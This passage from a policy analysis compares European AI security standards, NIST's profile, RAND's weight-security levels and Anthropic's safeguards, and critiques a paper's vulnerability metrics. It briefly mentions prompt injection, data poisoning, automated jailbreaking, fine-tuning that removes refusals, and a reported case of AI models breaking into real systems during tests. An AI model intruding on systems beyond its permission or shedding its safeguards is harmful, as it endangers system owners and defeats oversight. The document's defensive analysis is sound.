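CEN-CENELEC's drafters also accept that techniques for securing AI are still developing and do not suit every system. A provider that cannot reasonably apply a particular technique can use an alternative and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible, because a rigid list would require some companies to use methods that do not work on their models. However, the provider writes the justification itself, and for most high-risk systems no outsider has to read it before the product goes on sale.

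The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long and lacks the five-part structure the draft uses for data poisoning. That page may matter more than most of the others to a company whose screening product is built on a language model.

### Where the draft stands

The draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026. Comments closed in Germany on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. In the summer, CEN-CENELEC's catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but it does not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry. After publication, the standard would still have to be cited in the Official Journal. Even if it is published on time, providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems will have less than 11 months to apply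 the finished text before their legal duties begin on 2 December 2027.

The committee took three years to produce a draft for public comment after the Commission formally requested AI standards in May 2023. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported that standards bodies had often struggled to agree on which new documents they needed and what each should cover. Drawing on many people's expertise takes time, especially when they disagree. ETSI moved faster partly because it started from a finished British text.

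To speed up work on AI standards, CEN-CENELEC has introduced a temporary measure that lets a standard skip the final formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a mistake that a reviewer has found in its provisions on poisoning could remain in the standard that companies follow in 2027.

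Standards bodies are also less open than a legislature. Any interested party in a member country can comment during the enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But DIN charges from €149.80 for a copy of the draft. In late November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In the screening example, the employers and software companies could probably afford to send someone to the meetings, but the applicants, whose data is at stake, probably could not.

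### Standards for managing security

Unlike a technical standard, ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the organisation to decide which parts of its business to include, set its own criteria for accepting risks, and choose how to treat each risk. The organisation then compares its choices with a list of 93 controls and explains in writing which ones apply and why it has left out the others. A certificate covers this process, not a particular result such as how many fake records a fraudster would need to distort a model.

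ISO/IEC 42001, the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, appeared in December 2023 and covers more than security, including the effects of AI systems on people. An organisation already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse many of its existing processes, such as internal audits and management reviews.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the standard for complying with the AI Act, though many companies might have expected it to. Adam Leon Smith gives two reasons in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2024, the EU's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. Also, a standard that creates a presumption of conformity cannot let a provider make arbitrary decisions, such as picking controls from the lists in ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001. This freedom makes the two standards suitable for almost any organisation but unsuitable as proof that a product meets a legal requirement.

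CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, wrote EN 18286 to cover the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. In the draft that went to enquiry, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), "quality" means compliance with the Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, it also includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a product for screening job applicants could satisfy the employers who use it and still be of poor quality if it didn't comply with the Act.

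EN 18286 covers management responsibilities, design, testing, data management, suppliers, system changes, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Several directly affect security. In the poisoning case, the provisions on system changes should make someone consider what each retraining might do, and those on suppliers should make someone ask where outside data comes from. The standard can also supply some of the organisational discipline that prEN 18282 only recommends.

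CEN members completed a formal vote on EN 18286 on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On 19 October, the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal, Ingenieros.es reported. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the quality management requirements of Article 17, but the presumption does not cover the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Smith notes that independent assessors must examine the quality management system behind certain biometric systems, but the screening company would normally examine its own.

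### NIST's list of outcomes

The United States has no equivalent of the European system of harmonised standards for AI, but NIST is preparing a voluntary framework. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, applies NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its systems or limiting access to authorised people. It groups them under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The organisation chooses how to achieve each outcome and which to tackle first.

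The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" deals with protecting AI systems, "Defend" with using AI to protect ordinary networks, and "Thwart" with resisting attackers who use AI. A hospital that already organises its security around the NIST framework could use "Secure" to add a diagnostic model to its existing plans, without setting up a separate programme for AI.

A required outcome gives an organisation more freedom than a technical requirement. A company can meet the outcome "only authorised people can reach the training data" with passwords, hardware keys or a locked room, and the outcome still applies when the technology changes. But it is less helpful to a company that does not know how to achieve it. NIST is developing separate control overlays for AI systems to give more specific guidance.

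The profile is not yet finished. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in January 2026 that was meant to inform the next draft. Participants raised the need for consistent terms, guidance for specific risks and practical examples. They also discussed how stable the profile would be over time. This is a difficult question for any document on AI security, because organisations will not want to rearrange their plans every few months, but a text left unchanged for five years will not cover new attacks.

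### Can a weakly protected system pass?

Critics of management-system standards can point out that an organisation may follow the process and still have poor security. The screening company could list data poisoning in its risk register and make its head of data responsible. She might rate the probability as low because the company has never noticed an attack, and the directors might accept the risk and agree to review it next year. An auditor would find an assessment, an owner, a signed decision and a review date, so the company could get its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate even though the fraudster's attack with 400 fake applicants would still work.

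The company in this example has followed the standard, which lets an organisation set its own criteria for accepting risk. A careful rival that had spent €2 million more would receive the same certificate, so the certificate would do nothing to solve the used-car problem. It could make the problem worse by reassuring customers who would otherwise have asked for test results.

Supporters of process standards reasonably reply that technical measures need people to maintain them. A successful test shows only how one version of a system performed on one day, and the screening company produces a new version every three months. Someone has to repeat the test, notice unusual activity on an employer's account, and get the money to fix any problems found. A management system assigns these jobs to named people and requires their managers to check that the work is done.

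A risk process also lets a company respond to attacks that were unknown when the standard was written. A company with a working process could have added prompt injection to its risk register in 2022, as soon as its engineers read about it, without waiting for a revised standard. Directors who accept a risk also sign the decision. After a breach, a court or a customer could ask them to explain it, which may encourage them to think harder before they sign.

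These are good reasons for a company to run a management system, but weaker reasons for a customer to trust the certificate, because the customer cannot tell whether the directors thought hard or simply signed. An employer choosing screening software would learn more about poisoning from a test with a pass mark set in advance than from the certificate. The management system makes the company more likely to repeat that test after the next retraining.

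## The case for organisational practice

A management system can make someone responsible for repeating a poisoning test, but it cannot make her curious about a slightly odd result this quarter or make her manager give her a week to investigate it. People who put organisational practice first think that security depends mostly on this kind of curiosity and support. Few of them want to abolish laws or standards, but they would rather a company spent its next €100,000 on engineers who know its system than on proving that it follows a published list.

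### What a list can miss

Attackers can read published standards. Suppose a standard told companies that sell hiring software to investigate any employer that recorded more than 100 hires with the same qualification in one quarter. The fraudster who planted 400 fake applicants through one employer's account would instead break into five accounts and plant 80 through each. The company would pass its audit, and its model would still learn to favour the invented training course. This argument applies mainly to measures that try to recognise an attack, and not to measures like hardware security keys, which work just as well against a thief who knows that the company uses them.

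Attackers can also choose among many methods, and a strong defence against one does not protect a company against the others. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribery and armed break-ins.

Much security work consists of judgements about a particular system. ETSI's standard limits the retailer's email assistant to the permissions it needs, but somebody who knows the business has to decide whether the assistant needs to issue refunds. RAND's researchers warn that a very flexible framework may leave an organisation insecure even if it follows every instruction, while a very prescriptive one may lead it to focus on the listed requirements instead of its own needs.

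A security control fails if staff work around it. If an engineer has to wait two days for permission to use a model's weights, she may keep a copy on her own machine to avoid asking again, and a thief can then steal that copy instead of the well-guarded original. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Giving researchers a convenient way to work without such copies takes more effort than banning the copies, but it probably achieves more.

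Finally, organisations tend to spend money and time on whatever an auditor will look at, a problem familiar to people who have prepared for inspections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reports an example. The company used to require itself to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. It found that this schedule pushed teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough, so it changed the interval to six months. The example concerns tests of what models can do, not of how well the company guards them, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a looser schedule.

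Supporters of this view include security researchers, practitioners and AI developers. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and wanted its recommendations to inform security teams' decisions "rather than supersede them". The team quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He means that defenders should shrink the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach, instead of relying on finding each bug. Deciding what to remove takes someone who knows what the system is for. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

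### Practice at a frontier developer

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the security measures it planned in October 2024 for more dangerous models. An engineer who wanted access to the model weights would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device, and the access would be temporary. Researchers would get tools that let them do most of their work without accessing the weights. Staff laptops would run only approved software, and the security team would plant fake model weights to attract intruders and set off an alarm.

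A standard could list most of these controls, and the EU's code of practice does list several, but how well they work depends on organisational practice. Someone has to make the researchers' tools good enough that nobody wants to avoid them, and someone has to answer the alarm if an intruder opens the fake weights, even at night.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link", which means getting many small things right. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

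Anthropic has also automated some of its attacks on its own safeguards. It compared an automated system with outside testers paid to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. The test covered jailbreaks, not theft, and Anthropic ran it and judged the results itself. Still, a company that can attack its own defences every few days will find new weaknesses much sooner than one that waits for an annual audit.

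Organisational practice can also include delaying a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed a release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. In August, the company had admitted to a "failure of operational security" after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes it then made.

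### Five levels of attacker

A company that relies on judgement still needs a way to decide how much security is enough. RAND researchers proposed five security levels for model weights and defined each by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Each level also includes the measures from all the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
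| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
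| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

To build the levels, the researchers asked experts to rate how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against an attack normally belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. For example, if an eavesdropping technique scored 1 for amateurs, professionals and criminals but 3 for an intelligence agency, the defence against it would first appear at SL4, and a developer worried only about criminals could leave it out. Eight of the 38 attacks fit this pattern.

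This is more informative than requiring "appropriate" security, because a company must say whom it expects to keep out. The EU code's Security Goal works in a similar way. But the levels rest on expert opinion, not on evidence of which defences have stopped which thieves. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

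They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software can ease this disagreement, since a researcher who can run experiments through a restricted interface does not need a copy of the weights.

RAND's researchers wrote that the measures were neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They considered only the theft of weights, not data poisoning or most prompt injection, so a developer could reach SL4 and still sell an email assistant that leaks customer records. Some of the measures are organisational and hard to audit. For example, at SL2 managers promote a "security mindset", and at SL4 the security team can refuse compromises that other departments want.

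### From the highest level to a draft standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since turned that level into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft requirements assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

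The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used American catalogue of security controls. A developer would train its models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections. Inside this network, it would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", which run only code that staff have tested and signed. Buildings would follow much the same construction rules as American intelligence facilities. Staff who enter the most sensitive areas unescorted would go through the deepest vetting and work there in pairs.

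A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if the other defences failed. As an illustration, copying two terabytes of weights out of an enclave that could send only 100 kilobytes a second would take more than seven months, which would give security staff time to notice the theft. The same connection could still carry about 30 pages of plain text every second. However, some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits could also make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because larger amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted drives.

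Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though not all contributors necessarily endorse all of it. Others in their field distrust lists of controls, but these practitioners helped write one because a company cannot improvise a shielded building or a new kind of chip after discovering that a foreign intelligence service wants its model. Thiergart and colleagues started with the requirements that take years to prepare. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker.

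Anthropic's experience with isolated networks shows why trying out a design can be as useful as writing it down. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the corresponding physical security.

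Gekker and colleagues think even a very good company can do only so much by itself. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's top priority. A proposal published by the American think tank IFP draws on the RAND levels and calls for a national "sprint" towards SL5.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also applies the approach to know-how, the techniques that make AI systems better, and lists 44 ways to obtain them. A researcher could give some of these techniques away in a short conversation, which encryption cannot prevent. RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and it is hard to see how a standard could prescribe much about what people say in private conversation.

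### Stronger security for more capable models

Developers' own safety frameworks tie the level of protection to what a model can do. A company has little reason to build a bunker for a model that can barely write an email, but the same protection might be too weak for one that can help design a weapon. Anthropic's policy uses thresholds of this kind. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. Three of its four thresholds deal with theft:

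| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its present protections, called ASL-3 | Show that misuse or theft will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely; guard against opportunistic thieves |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
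| Do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Complete ambitious security research projects; monitor all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4; limits on every insider, including the chief executive |

The difference between the last two columns matters. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and turned the stricter measures into recommendations for the industry. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The two rival firms in the case for binding rules face the same problem. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

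By Anthropic's own dates, its models could also cross the research threshold before it finishes strengthening its security. It thinks they could plausibly do so as soon as early 2027, but its main goal for strengthening security across the company has a target date of 1 July 2027. Even then, it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. Anthropic still expects to have met most of its goals by the time its models cross the threshold.

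### Easy to relax, hard to check

A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed their scope so that they no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is serious, but RAND's experts generally considered insiders a significant danger, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the change because of its analysis or its deadline.

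The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the rewritten policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe enough, then judges the argument itself. The same happens in ordinary companies when managers approve their own risk assessments. Anthropic warned in an earlier statement, *Frontier model security*, that security can seem unnecessary "when everything is going well".

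Supporters of organisational practice argue that attackers learn from published checklists. If so, a company should not publish the details of its defences, and Anthropic leaves some of them out of its public roadmap. This makes practice harder to check, because without the details customers and the public have to rely on the company's own account.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a broader criticism in *Security practices in AI development*. They conclude that the practices around language models led people to accept developers' claims that the models are safe, even though the underlying tools cannot guarantee safety.

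They have in mind alignment training and red teaming. Alignment training adjusts a model to people's preferences, typically by having people rank its answers, training a second model to predict the rankings, and using that model's scores to correct the original. Red teaming means attacking the model to find harmful answers that the training failed to prevent. Both have limits. People give incomplete or inconsistent rankings, and the second model may generalise wrongly from them. Testers cannot try every input. Even a simple program with 30 successive yes-or-no decisions can run in more than a billion ways (2^30), and a language model accepts far more inputs than that. A thousand safe answers are therefore evidence that the next one will be safe, but they do not guarantee it.

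According to Spelda and Stritecky, developers fill this gap with routines and announcements that reassure the public and regulators, such as rounds of red teaming and ambitious research programmes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, gave red teaming a prominent role. Spelda and Stritecky treat this prominence as a sign that the government had accepted alignment and testing as sufficient.

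Spelda and Stritecky are convincing about the limits of the tools, but less so about why the government required red teaming. Officials may have known that it was imperfect and required it because they had nothing better, a possibility that Spelda and Stritecky partly concede. Their argument also fits jailbreaks and prompt injection, which exploit inputs that nobody tested, better than it fits the theft of weights, where an engineer can calculate how long a limit on outgoing data would delay a thief. But the two problems are connected, because anyone who stole the weights could probably remove the model's refusals with little training. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's alignment.

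### The reply

Defenders of practice can point out that law and standards cannot offer a guarantee either, since no authority or certifier can test every input. If nobody can offer a guarantee, repeated testing by people who know the system is more useful than a single test by outsiders unfamiliar with it. Spelda and Stritecky themselves want better practice, with more varied testers and more use of small, specialised models that are easier to test.

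A company that can change its own rules can weaken them, but it can also strengthen them by adding a defence the week its engineers learn of a new attack. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, which is how outsiders know that the policy stopped covering sophisticated insiders. The company shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and has channels for them to report breaches of the policy. It also regards published goals as a "forcing function", because they set a date for departments that would otherwise put security off.

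Outside reviewers could partly solve the problem of secrecy by reading what the public cannot. Anthropic's policy requires at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company to examine any risk report that covers a model past the research threshold and omits important information from its public version. The reviewer can publish its disagreements. This is a useful check, but it applies only to the most capable models, and the company chooses the reviewer with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A yearly outside review covers all the policy's main procedures but does not assess whether they improved safety.

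The reply is therefore more convincing about flexibility than about trust. Anthropic seems to agree, since it says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge all frontier developers' safety arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps.

### Where the three camps part

Thoughtful supporters of law, standards and practice agree on more than their arguments suggest. They accept that a company may spend too little when other people bear the losses, that a document protects nothing until somebody acts on it, and that no set of measures will stop every attack. Most also want someone outside the company to check the most dangerous systems. They disagree about which of the three deserves the most reliance, and that depends largely on five questions of fact:

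1. Do the standards cover the attacks? If they leave out common ways of attacking AI systems, a company can comply fully and remain exposed, and its engineers' judgement matters more.
2. Do organisations that adopt standards suffer fewer breaches? A simple comparison could mislead, because careful organisations may be more likely to adopt a standard in the first place.
3. Can buyers trust a security certificate? It helps them to reward careful sellers only if careless ones fail to get it.
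4. Do organisations do what their rules and policies say? Legal duties and voluntary promises both lose most of their value if companies ignore them without consequences.
5. Do culture and accountability change security? The case for practice assumes that managers can change how people behave and that this prevents breaches. The case for law assumes that managers will make the effort if they expect to answer for a failure.

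## Do the standards cover the attacks?

A buyer or an engineer should be able to tell whether the standards cover the attacks by reading them. Researchers who have read such documents line by line found this hard, because they had to decide what counts as a gap, how serious each gap is, and whether the document was meant to address it.

### An audit of three AI frameworks

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) audited three documents that organisations use to manage AI risks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from January 2023. The AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit comes from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. ALTAI is a 2020 EU checklist for organisations to assess whether their AI is trustworthy.

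Five researchers who had not written the paper read the documents independently and noted every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They discarded any concern on which they could not reach consensus. The team measured the researchers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The scores were 0.88 for NIST's framework, 0.84 for the UK toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above the team's threshold of 0.8 for high agreement.

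Four industry experts then reviewed a sample weighted towards the most serious concerns, and the researchers kept a concern only if at least three of the experts accepted it. They excluded 12 concerns on the experts' advice. For example, the researchers had thought that nobody could enforce the UK toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer. After talking to the experts, they accepted that a company could document each consultation.

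The audit found 136 concerns and assigned each to one of four root causes:

- *Under-defined process*: instructions are missing. NIST's framework is unclear about how to retire a model that came from another company.
- *Ambiguous specification*: readers could interpret the wording differently. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.
- *Data vulnerability*: following the text could expose sensitive data. The UK toolkit suggests mapping where data flows but does not require it.
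- *Unenforceable control*: nobody could enforce the measure as written. NIST's framework calls for "regular tracking" but does not specify how often or by what method.

| | NIST framework | ALTAI | UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| Under-defined process | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| Unenforceable control | 10 | 0 | 2 |
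| Rated extremely high risk | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Rated high risk | 30 | 17 | 16 |

Madhavan and colleagues conclude that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the UK toolkit remain unresolved. The team devised the metrics behind both figures, so what the figures mean depends on the formulas used.

### One concern, four metrics

Each concern has a risk score, which is its probability, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), multiplied by its severity, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). The highest possible score is therefore 20. The paper builds four metrics on these ratings:

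| Metric | Formula | What the paper takes it to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index (RSI) | Sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns | How severe the risks are overall |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) | Sum of the risk scores under one cause ÷ sum of all risk scores | How much of the risk that cause contributes |
| Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) | For each cause: its share of the concerns × its RCVS; then add up the results | How exposed a system is to attack |
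| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100 | How many serious risks remain unaddressed |

The results were:

| | NIST framework | ALTAI | UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSI | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Average RCVS | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| AVPI | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| CSGP | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |

The UK toolkit's advice on mapping data flows is optional, so the screening company could skip the map and never notice that 200 employers can add records to its training data. If the researchers rated this concern as likely (4) and critical (3), its risk score would be 12. The toolkit has 30 concerns with an average score of 10.10, so their scores total 303.

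The concern then adds 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4, to the toolkit's RSI of 10.10. It adds 12 ÷ 303, or about 0.04, to the RCVS for data vulnerabilities. Since 11 of the 30 concerns are data vulnerabilities, it adds 11/30 × 0.04, or about 0.015, to the AVPI of 0.30. It also counts as high risk, so it adds 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points, to the CSGP of 80%.

Another researcher might reasonably think that this problem would cause only occasional (3) and moderate (2) harm. The risk score would then be 6, and the RSI would fall to 9.90 and the CSGP to 76.7%, with no change to the toolkit. The high agreement scores don't show that the probability and severity ratings are reliable, because they measure whether the researchers found the same concerns. The researchers settled their differences over the ratings by discussion.

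### What the percentages mean

The researchers listed passages in NIST's framework that they considered faulty, and the CSGP of 69.23% is the proportion of these that they rated as serious. They did not start with a list of attacks and check how many the framework covered. The claim that the framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed is therefore misleading, because it sounds as if the framework deals with the other 30.77%, when those are also unaddressed.

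As a result, a document can improve and get a worse score. The paper lists 19 concerns of high or extremely high risk in the UK toolkit and 11 of medium risk. If the ICO fixed all 11 medium-risk concerns, the CSGP would rise to 100% because only serious concerns would be left.

The average RCVS has a simpler flaw, which is that it depends only on the number of causes. Each cause's score is a share of a total, so the scores always add up to 1. ALTAI's average is 0.33 (1/3) because its concerns have three causes, and the other two documents average 0.25 (1/4) because theirs have four. Madhavan and colleagues treat the higher number as a sign that ALTAI's weaknesses are concentrated in under-defined processes. Under-defined processes do account for 19 of ALTAI's 28 concerns, but the average would be 0.33 however the concerns were divided among the three causes.

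The AVPI mostly measures the same concentration. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding up the squares gives 0.29 for NIST's framework, 0.51 for ALTAI and 0.30 for the UK toolkit, the same as the published results. The risk scores therefore make almost no difference, and the formula includes no information about attackers. If ALTAI had another 15 ambiguous passages of average risk, its AVPI would fall to about 0.42, and it would count as safer by this measure.

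The published CSGP figures also conflict with the paper's own ratings. Dividing the number of high and extremely high concerns by the total gives 62.8% for NIST's framework, 60.7% for ALTAI and 63.3% for the UK toolkit. This may be because the paper has two rules for concerns that are likely but only moderately severe, with a formula in the main text classing them as high risk and a table in the appendix classing them as medium. Five such concerns in NIST's framework, four in ALTAI and five in the UK toolkit would account for the whole difference.

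Madhavan and colleagues posted a second version of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2025 with the same metrics and results. Its discussion section still gives NIST's framework a CSGP of 56.41% and ALTAI an AVPI of 4.23, although the AVPI cannot exceed 1. These figures look like leftovers from earlier formulas. The percentages are not a reliable measure of how well the three documents protect AI systems.

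The list of faulty passages is more useful. Five people working separately largely agreed on them, and an engineer can check that "regular tracking" gives no frequency. But many of the concerns have little to do with attackers. The paper's examples include the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020, IBM's cancer treatment software and a fatal accident with a self-driving Uber car, none of which involved an attack.

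The audited documents were not written as security standards either. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), "secure and resilient" is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework. Madhavan and colleagues accept that the documents may serve their original purposes well, and say the problem is that organisations use them as security guides. Companies have had reasons to rely on them. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, so a company could have had a defence in court without having done much about prompt injection.

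The evidence that such reliance has led to breaches is poor. *Security-First AI Governance* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), a set of workshop slides, states that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems. The paper gives the same number as an increase in AI-related breaches, and cites a news article whose headline mentions 55 "AI incidents" but not breaches or compliance.

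The slides contain the start of a better test. They link gaps in the documents to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI. For instance, they link unclear rules about credentials to the theft of logins. Starting from the catalogue and checking which methods each document covers would give the percentage of known attack methods covered, which is what readers expect such a figure to measure.

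### The study it was modelled on

The method comes from *Compliance Cautions* (2020), in which Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues audited three conventional cybersecurity standards: the rules for protecting American federal tax information, the payment card industry's standard (PCI DSS) and a standard for the electric grid. They found 148 issues and sorted them by the same four root causes.

This study is more convincing, mainly because the experts could compare the findings with real systems. Of the 49 issues they assessed, they confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency and could inspect a network that held tax data. Those two confirmed 17 of the 20 issues they looked at.

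The standards also suited the method better, because organisations have to follow them and all four experts had seen auditors use them as line-by-line checklists. The New York team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one audit. A vague sentence in such a standard can determine what an organisation does, whereas the same sentence in a voluntary framework like NIST's is more likely to prompt discussion.

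Some of the issues were serious. The tax standard did not require technicians to check a backup before restoring it, so after an attack they could reinstall the intruder's software along with the data. The payment card standard covered only the part of a network that holds card data. A company could pass the audit with no protection on neighbouring machines, from which an attacker might reach that data. The draft European standard, prEN 18282, also leaves out ordinary networks.

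Stevens and colleagues also found that the New York experts rated the issues as significantly less likely to cause harm than the researchers had, but the two groups' severity ratings did not differ significantly. One expert said he found it hard to ignore his agency's other defences. Even so, the difference is a reason to be cautious about the AI study, in which probability determines half of every risk score.

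The tax standard also shows how little we can learn from the CSGP. Stevens and colleagues considered it the weakest of the three documents they studied, and found 81 issues in it. Only 15 were high or extremely high risk, so its CSGP is 18.5%. By that measure it would look far better than NIST's AI framework, although different people rated the issues in the two documents.

New York had closed some of the gaps itself. A board reviewed every request to change a system, and an automatic monitor raised an alarm when anyone connected a new device. The tax standard included neither measure. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a wider pattern, in which organisations add their own measures where they believe a mandatory programme falls short. This supports the case for organisational practice, but only for organisations that notice the gaps and can afford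 to close them.

The drafting problems in these results also apply to AI, because "significant change" is as vague in a rule about retraining a model as in one about a tax database. But the results can't be used to predict how many issues an AI standard would have, since that depends on the length of the document and how strict the readers are.

### Do newer standards close the gaps?

The AI audit finished in May 2024. Two months later, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which covers 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions, and it is now revising the framework itself. ETSI's standard, unlike the three audited documents, deals specifically with attacks and contains mandatory provisions. Here is how it handles eight of the concerns from the audit:

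| Concern in the older document | What the ETSI standard requires | Is the gap closed? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework: no explicit channel for outsiders to report problems | A published policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Yes |
| UK toolkit: mapping data flows is optional | An inventory of assets and the connections between them | Mostly |
| NIST framework: unclear how to retire other companies' systems and models | Secure disposal of data and settings at the end of a system's life | Mostly |
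| NIST framework: poor logging practices | Logs of what the system and its users do, though analysing them is only a recommendation | Partly |
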